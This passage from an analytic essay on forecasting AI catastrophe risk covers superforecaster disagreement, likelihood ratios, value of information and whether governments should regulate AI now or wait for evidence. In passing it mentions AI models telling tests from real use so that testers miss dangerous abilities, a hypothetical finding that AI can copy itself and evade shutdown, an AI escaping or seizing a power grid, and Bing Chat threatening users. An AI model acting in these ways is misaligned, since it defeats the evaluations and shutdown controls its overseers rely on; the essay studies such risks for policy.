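Others replied that the superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several concerned participants had records at least as good. A participant in the study noted that FRI had chosen these particular superforecasters because they disagreed. One of the two domain experts in the skeptic group said that selection explained why the skeptics' estimates started low, but that they could still have risen by a few points if closer study had exposed flaws in the skeptics' reasoning. The first reader conceded having overstated the case, but noted that the XPT's superforecasters, who had not been chosen for their skepticism, had barely moved either.

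The objection about selection partly applies even to the middle position. FRI chose the skeptics after they had argued about AI in the XPT and still put the risk below 1%, so it was partly selecting people who had already heard the arguments and not been persuaded. When their estimates again did not move, that was weaker evidence against the arguments than the same result from newcomers would have been.

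The suspicion that the concerned group is attached to the idea of catastrophe is also open to doubt, because its members' estimates moved only downward during the study. But some members lowered their estimates because of the growing response to AI risk, and people who work on AI safety might be glad to believe that others are finally listening.

FRI's data can't show whether worldview or motive matters more, because both would lead each side to trust its own arguments and experts. But a motivated reasoner should judge a method more strictly when the result is unwelcome, while someone with a consistent worldview should judge it the same way whatever the result. To test this, a researcher could describe a safety test to forecasters and have half of them rate the test's quality before seeing the result and half afterwards. If ratings depend on whether the result suits the rater's side, motive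 is at least part of the explanation. Some dependence would be reasonable, since a surprising result is itself a reason to suspect the method, so the researcher should also ask forecasters how surprising they found the result.

### Questions that separate the explanations

The most useful follow-up is to ask for the likelihood ratio directly. The researcher asks the forecaster in how many of 1,000 futures that end in catastrophe the event would have happened by 2030, and in how many of 1,000 futures that don't. These questions should be on a separate page from the conditional forecasts, to keep the forecaster from choosing numbers to match those forecasts.

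Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% says 400 and 20. The ratio is 20, so she should go up to about 2% if the event happens. If she has already said that she would go up to only 0.12%, her answers conflict. Ordinary underreaction is unlikely to explain so large a conflict, because her answer implies an exponent of 0.06, and the lowest average in Benjamin's review was 0.20. She may have misunderstood one of the questions, though, so the researcher should show her the conflict and ask which answer she wants to change:

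- If she changes the 400 to 24, she considers the event nearly undiagnostic.
- If she raises the 0.12% to 2%, her first answer was a slip.
- If she understands the conflict and still keeps every number, she is entrenched by her own account.

The researcher can also ask the forecaster to name the least dramatic event that would double her estimate, and to say how likely she thinks it is. A skeptic at 0.1% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to double her estimate. A concerned forecaster at 25% would need a ratio of 3, and the researcher should also ask her what would halve her estimate. A forecaster who names a modest event and gives it a fair chance of happening has made a commitment that others can check later.

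Some forecasters won't be able to name anything short of the catastrophe itself that would raise their estimate. That doesn't prove they are entrenched, because they may expect the danger to arrive without warning. But if they do, years without a warning shouldn't reassure them much. Similarly, a skeptic who says the case for AI risk lacks real-life examples should be ready to raise her estimate when good examples appear. If she isn't, the lack of examples was never an important reason for her low estimate.

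The forecaster should also write down in advance which versions of the event she wouldn't count, and why. A skeptical forecaster might say she would ignore a METR finding based only on written plans for replication. That reservation is sensible if she states it in 2023, but if she first mentions it in 2030, after METR has made the finding, it is hard to distinguish from an excuse.

### Reporting the estimate with its tests

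A forecaster who calls her estimate "robust" leaves readers to guess what could change it. It is better to give the date, the evidence she considered and the answer for each outcome, and to admit what she hasn't considered. The illustrative skeptic could write:

> As of May 2023, I put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%. I think there is a 1% chance that METR or a similar body will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. I would raise my estimate to 1% if that happened and lower it to 0.09% if it didn't. I haven't worked out how I would respond to several such warnings together.

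## Using expected updates to decide whether to regulate now or wait

A government deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know how far its risk estimate might move and what it would do at each estimate. FRI's VOI measures only the movement, so it can be high even if nobody would act differently afterward. The decision value of information is the gain from choosing an action after learning the answer rather than before, so it is zero if no answer would change the choice.

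Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a regulation costing 3 units would halve the risk. If the risk is *p*, the regulation prevents an expected loss of 50 × *p*, so it pays when *p* is above 6%. All of these numbers are invented. The table applies the 6% rule to Alice and three other forecasters from earlier examples:

| Forecaster and current estimate | Estimate after a "yes" or a "no" | POM | Best choice | Decision value |
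|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster, 25% | 6.2% or 29.7% | 5.2% | Regulate either way | 0 |
| Alice, 20% | 28% or 15.7% | 2.1% | Regulate either way | 0 |
| Skeptic, 1% | 3.37% or 0.41% | 9.5% | Don't regulate either way | 0 |
| Superforecaster, 0.1% | 10% or 0.05% | 25% | Regulate only after a "yes" | 0.01 |

The worried forecaster would still narrowly favor regulation if her estimate fell by three quarters. Only the superforecaster would change course, by regulating after a "yes". That would gain 2 units, but the superforecaster gives a "yes" a 0.5% chance, so the information is worth a hundredth of a unit.

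These results depend on the stakes. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000 units, regulation would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.6%. The skeptic, at 1%, would then favor regulation but drop it if the same crux resolved "no", and learning the answer would be worth 0.76 units to her.

### The price of waiting

Now take a government whose estimate is 10%. Regulating today would prevent an expected loss of 5 units and cost 3, for a net benefit of 2. But the government could wait for a signal that has a 20% chance of appearing. The signal would raise the estimate to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%.

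Delay has a price, because regulation may work less well on systems that companies have already built and sold. Call the share of its effectiveness left after the delay *d*. If the signal appears, regulation prevents 15*d* units of expected loss and costs 3. If it doesn't, the estimate is below 6% and the government does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 × (15*d* − 3), or 3*d* − 0.6. (When *d* is below 0.2, regulation doesn't pay even after the signal, and waiting is worth zero.)

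The table compares this shaky 10% forecast with a firm 10% forecast. Seeing the same signal would raise the firm forecast only to 11%, and not seeing it would lower the forecast to 9.75%. Regulating now is worth 2 units in every row.

| Effectiveness left after waiting | Value of waiting, shaky 10% | Value of waiting, firm 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
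| 70% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the shaky estimate, waiting is better only if *d* is above about 0.87, and it can gain at most 0.4 units, the decision value of the signal. That gain comes from the 80% chance of learning that regulation isn't worth it, in which case not regulating saves 3 units and gives up 2.5 units of protection. With the firm estimate, the government would regulate whatever it learned, so waiting gains nothing and usually loses something.

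In this model, waiting makes sense only if the estimate is uncertain enough that it could cross the 6% threshold and the delay would do little harm. Uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason to wait, though people often treat it as one.

The signal must also be hard to miss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers may overlook dangerous abilities. Suppose testers miss the signal half the time, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Detecting the signal still raises the estimate to 30%, but the chance of detecting it falls to 10%, and not detecting it lowers the estimate only to 7.8%. Since 7.8% is above the 6% threshold, the government should regulate either way and no longer has a reason to wait.

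The same reasoning can favor not regulating AI. Suppose the estimate is a firm 2% that would rise to 3% with the signal and fall to 1.75% without it. Regulating today would lose 2 units, and regulating after the signal would still not produce a net benefit, so more research on this crux wouldn't help with this decision.

Now suppose the 2% estimate is less resilient, with a 5% chance that a signal raises it to 21% and a 95% chance that it falls to 1%. The government still shouldn't regulate today, but it should watch for the signal and prepare to act. This plan is worth 0.11 units if the regulation would keep half its effectiveness after the delay, and 0.38 if it would keep all of it. So the government could reasonably spend up to about 0.26 units on drafting rules and training inspectors in advance, if doing so would preserve the other half.

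All of this assumes the forecaster's answers can be trusted. An entrenched forecaster's estimates look as firm as a resilient one's, so the government should first check whether its forecaster is entrenched or resilient.

### When a choice is hard to reverse

For more than 50 years, economists have studied whether to act now or wait to learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered the development of natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If developers flood a valley to build a dam, nobody can restore it, but if they wait, they can still build the dam later. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk should therefore build only if the expected profit exceeds the value of still being able to respond to what one learns, which economists call quasi-option value. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions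 Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

Whether this favors regulating AI depends on which choice is irreversible, like the dam. People worried about AI will say that releasing a dangerous system is irreversible, while opponents of regulation will say the same of a law that drives an industry abroad or creates an agency that nobody can abolish.

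Charles Kolstad examined a dispute with this structure in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996). Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before learning how harmful they are. But a power company can't recover what it spends on equipment to cut them, which is a reason to wait. The prospect of learning can therefore favor either course. The persistence of the gases also matters less than it seems to, because people can make up for past emissions by emitting less later. Persistence should change today's decision only if people might learn that even cutting emissions to zero wouldn't be enough.

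In the decision model, *d* accounts for what the government loses by delaying, and the government can never recover the 3-unit cost of regulating. Suppose instead that it could regulate now and repeal the law if no signal appears. Repeal would give up 2.5 units of protection, so it makes sense only if it saves more than that. If repeal recovers 90% of the cost, regulating now is worth 2.16 units instead of 2, and waiting is better only if *d* is above 0.92. If repeal recovers the whole cost, regulating now is worth 2.4 units and waiting is never better. An expiry date can therefore be a good answer to someone who wants more evidence first, provided that the costs stop when the law expires.

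The choice between acting now and waiting also depends on attitudes to risk. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models people who consume something that may harm them later, and who will learn more about the harm before they consume again. Expecting better information lets them take more risk today, because they will be able to adjust. It also makes their future choices more variable, which gives cautious people a reason to hold back now. The second effect outweighs the first if people's prudence (how strongly uncertainty makes them save) is more than twice their aversion to risk. For a common family of utility functions, this happens only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Economists often assume a higher figure, so under this model the prospect of better science could be a reason to be less careful today.

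### Two models of AI adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled an economy whose sectors can each keep an old technology or switch to a faster-improving new one such as AI. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, but a disaster becomes less likely with each year that passes without one. If the technology does turn out to have such uses, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

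In their example, there is initially a 20% probability that a disaster is coming, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. If the disaster happened, half of the sectors that had switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back, and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The best plan introduces the technology in the least dangerous sectors first. It takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

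Faster progress should slow adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, society loses little by starting a few years later. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology at different rates in different sectors, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous ones.

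These results depend on several assumptions:

- Society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology.
- Adoption is partly irreversible.
- A disaster would do more damage than the technology does good. Where the damage is smaller, faster progress speeds up adoption.
- The planner is neutral toward risk, so all the caution comes from irreversibility.
- The new technology improves more slowly than the 4% rate at which society discounts the future. As the two rates converge, the model recommends almost no adoption, so the 60-year figure comes from near an extreme.

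In this model, the only new information comes from the disaster itself. A crux such as the METR question could give a warning beforehand, and if it were reliable, the absence of a warning might justify faster adoption.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover harms by using AI, so slower adoption also means slower learning about those harms.

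With invented numbers, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. Ignoring discounting, and with no chance to learn, it is worth adopting if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that adopting it everywhere in the first period would reveal any harm, and people could then stop. The limit rises to 40%. At 30%, for example, they should expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, but they have a 70% chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second. (The January 2024 draft prints the formula for this limit with a sign error, but its own payoffs give 40%.)

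If people can't stop using AI once they adopt it, they should adopt it in only some of its possible uses at first. The chance to learn more makes optimists adopt AI more slowly and some pessimists adopt it sooner. With the same payoffs and a 20% probability of harm, people should start with two thirds of the possible uses, though they would adopt AI in all of them if they couldn't learn more. At 28%, they should start with about 43% of the uses, though they would adopt AI in none of them if they couldn't learn more.

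Gans was writing mainly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. Nobody can learn from an extinction in this way, so his argument applies to extinction risk only if using AI produces warnings well before a catastrophe. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, he recommends more small-scale experiments rather than a pause in development, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

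Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to future work. A researcher can ask forecasters which they expect by asking for the probability of seeing the signal by 2030 if the government allows wide use of AI, and again if it doesn't. If regulation would hide the signal, regulating has a drawback that the decision model above leaves out. But if the signal is itself a dangerous event, such as an AI system escaping, the government shouldn't encourage it to get evidence.

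### Evidence before or after regulation

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI's abilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power may miss the danger now that developers also improve models by using more computing power when the models run. But major laws usually take years to draft and put into effect, which reduces *d* even if the signal arrives promptly.

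Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but expected updates can help a government find out whether it faces a dilemma between regulating now and waiting for more evidence. If every plausible finding would leave its risk estimate on the same side of its threshold for regulating, more evidence of that kind won't help it choose.

Supporters of "evidence-based" AI policy want more evidence before governments adopt the most restrictive rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill about severe harms from advanced AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies, and called for research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. This position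 makes the most sense when a law would be expensive and hard to repeal.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. A record of safe operation can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

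Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced systems, requiring independent risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers and making developers report incidents. They expect the burden to be light, since leading companies have already promised some of these measures.

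Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and point out that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had undisclosed ties to industry. Readers should have known about those ties, but they don't make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes it in the same way. The two sides also agree on a good deal. Bommasani and his colleagues called for incident reporting and monitoring too, though without specifying what regulators should do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, likewise supports more transparency and reporting from developers.

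The decision model puts a price on such rules. When testers missed half of the signals, the crux had no decision value. A reporting rule that caught every signal would restore up to 0.4 units, so it would be worth adopting if it cost less. But if delay would be so damaging that the government should regulate now anyway, the reports could help only with later choices, such as repeal. (They might still make developers more careful, which is a separate benefit.)

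Expected updates also give both sides specific questions to answer. People who want to wait should name a result that would persuade them to regulate, and estimate how likely it is and how much protection the public would lose during the delay. If they can't name one, lack of evidence is probably not their main objection. People who want to regulate now should say what result would persuade them to repeal the law.

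### Commitments that depend on evidence

If-then commitments set a response in advance. For example, a developer might promise that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer will restrict access until safeguards improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, several of which include such commitments. As of February 2026, the frameworks covered different risks, set different thresholds and called for different responses. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. There was little evidence of how well they worked in practice.

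In the decision model, a good if-then commitment is a way to wait with a high *d*, because a regulator that has already written the rules and hired inspectors loses less time after the signal. The plan fails if nobody notices the signal, or if the developer abandons its promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

Expected updates can help in choosing the "if", which should be an event that would push the estimate past the threshold for action while there is still time for the "then" to work. An AI system seizing control of a power grid would alarm almost everyone, but it is a poor trigger if regulation would have lost most of its effectiveness by then. A modest test result is also a poor trigger if it wouldn't move anyone's estimate past 6%.

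### The case against using the probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to using the 10% in the calculation at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify an estimate to a skeptic. One is to count similar past events, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which has produced estimates that differ by factors of hundreds.

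A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, they calculate, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first was better. (By the same scoring rule, about 100,000 would do if both forecast the same events, which is still far more than anyone makes.)

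Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's estimate of, say, 10% isn't an explanation. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as research, or to companies using the forecasts.

In a comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if the estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. He agreed with the newsletter's advice to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In the decision model, a rule that costs 0.1 units and removes a tenth of the risk is worth adopting if the estimated risk is above 1%. A rule whose other benefits cover its cost, perhaps by reducing fraud or cyberattacks, is worth adopting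 at any estimate.

Asking for expected updates doesn't make a forecaster's 10% more reliable, and conditional estimates are open to the same objections. But it can give the government a better explanation for its decision. For example, the government could say, "Testers found that this system can copy itself and resist shutdown, which both sides had agreed would be alarming." People can examine and dispute that reason without trusting a forecaster.

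Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI risk, and that estimates therefore mostly reflect what people believed before they studied it. FRI's 2023 study supports this only in part. The answers to most near-term questions would hardly have changed the median participant's estimate, but many participants expected at least one answer to change theirs meaningfully.

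### When experts disagree about the risk and the crux

A government may have to choose between a skeptic's risk estimate of 0.1% and a concerned forecaster's estimate of 25%. If it combines them, the case for regulation depends on the method. The ordinary average of 12.6% favors regulation, but the geometric mean of the odds, which FRI uses for cruxes, gives 1.8%, which is too low to favor it.

Suppose they also disagree about the METR question, with the skeptic giving the finding a 1% chance and the concerned forecaster 25%. These are their groups' medians on the one-hour version. The concerned forecaster's conditional estimates below are invented. The policymaker in the last row sees a 20% chance that the concerned forecaster is right about all of these numbers and an 80% chance that the skeptic is.

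| | P(U) today | P(C) | P(U) if C happens | P(U) if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Concerned forecaster | 25% | 25% | 28% | 24% |
| Policymaker | 5.1% | 5.8% | 24.3% | 3.9% |

The finding wouldn't change either expert's advice, because the skeptic would stay below 6% and the concerned forecaster would stay well above it. But the finding would raise the policymaker's estimate from 5.1% to 24.3%, a much larger change than either expert would make. The finding is 25 times as likely if the concerned forecaster is right, so it would raise the policymaker's confidence in that forecaster from 20% to 86%.

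The crux therefore has a decision value of 0.53 units for the policymaker if waiting has no downside, even though its decision value is zero for both experts. Regulating today would lose about half a unit. Waiting for the finding is better if the delayed regulation would keep more than about a quarter of its effectiveness. A government that looked only at each expert's own decision value would miss the benefit of waiting.

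The decision depends heavily on the policymaker's 20%. At 30%, the estimate would start at 7.6%, and the government should regulate now unless waiting would do almost no harm (*d* above 0.98). The policymaker could base the 20% on the quality of the experts' arguments or their track records on AI progress, and should publish it with the decision. The calculation also assumes that one expert is exactly right, but both could be wrong.

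The decision is harder if the experts disagree about whether the finding is good or bad news, as some of FRI's concerned participants did. The policymaker then needs to know what other fact they disagree about. If it is the quality of safety testing, investigating that first may be more useful than waiting for the finding.

The experts may be able to agree on a law that takes effect only if METR makes the finding, even if they don't agree on any probability. By the skeptic's numbers, regulating today would lose 2.95 units, but the conditional law would lose only 0.025 because it would be very unlikely to take effect. By the concerned forecaster's numbers, regulating today would gain 9.5 units and the conditional law at most 2.75. She would get much less protection than she wants, but the skeptic would have little reason to oppose the conditional law.
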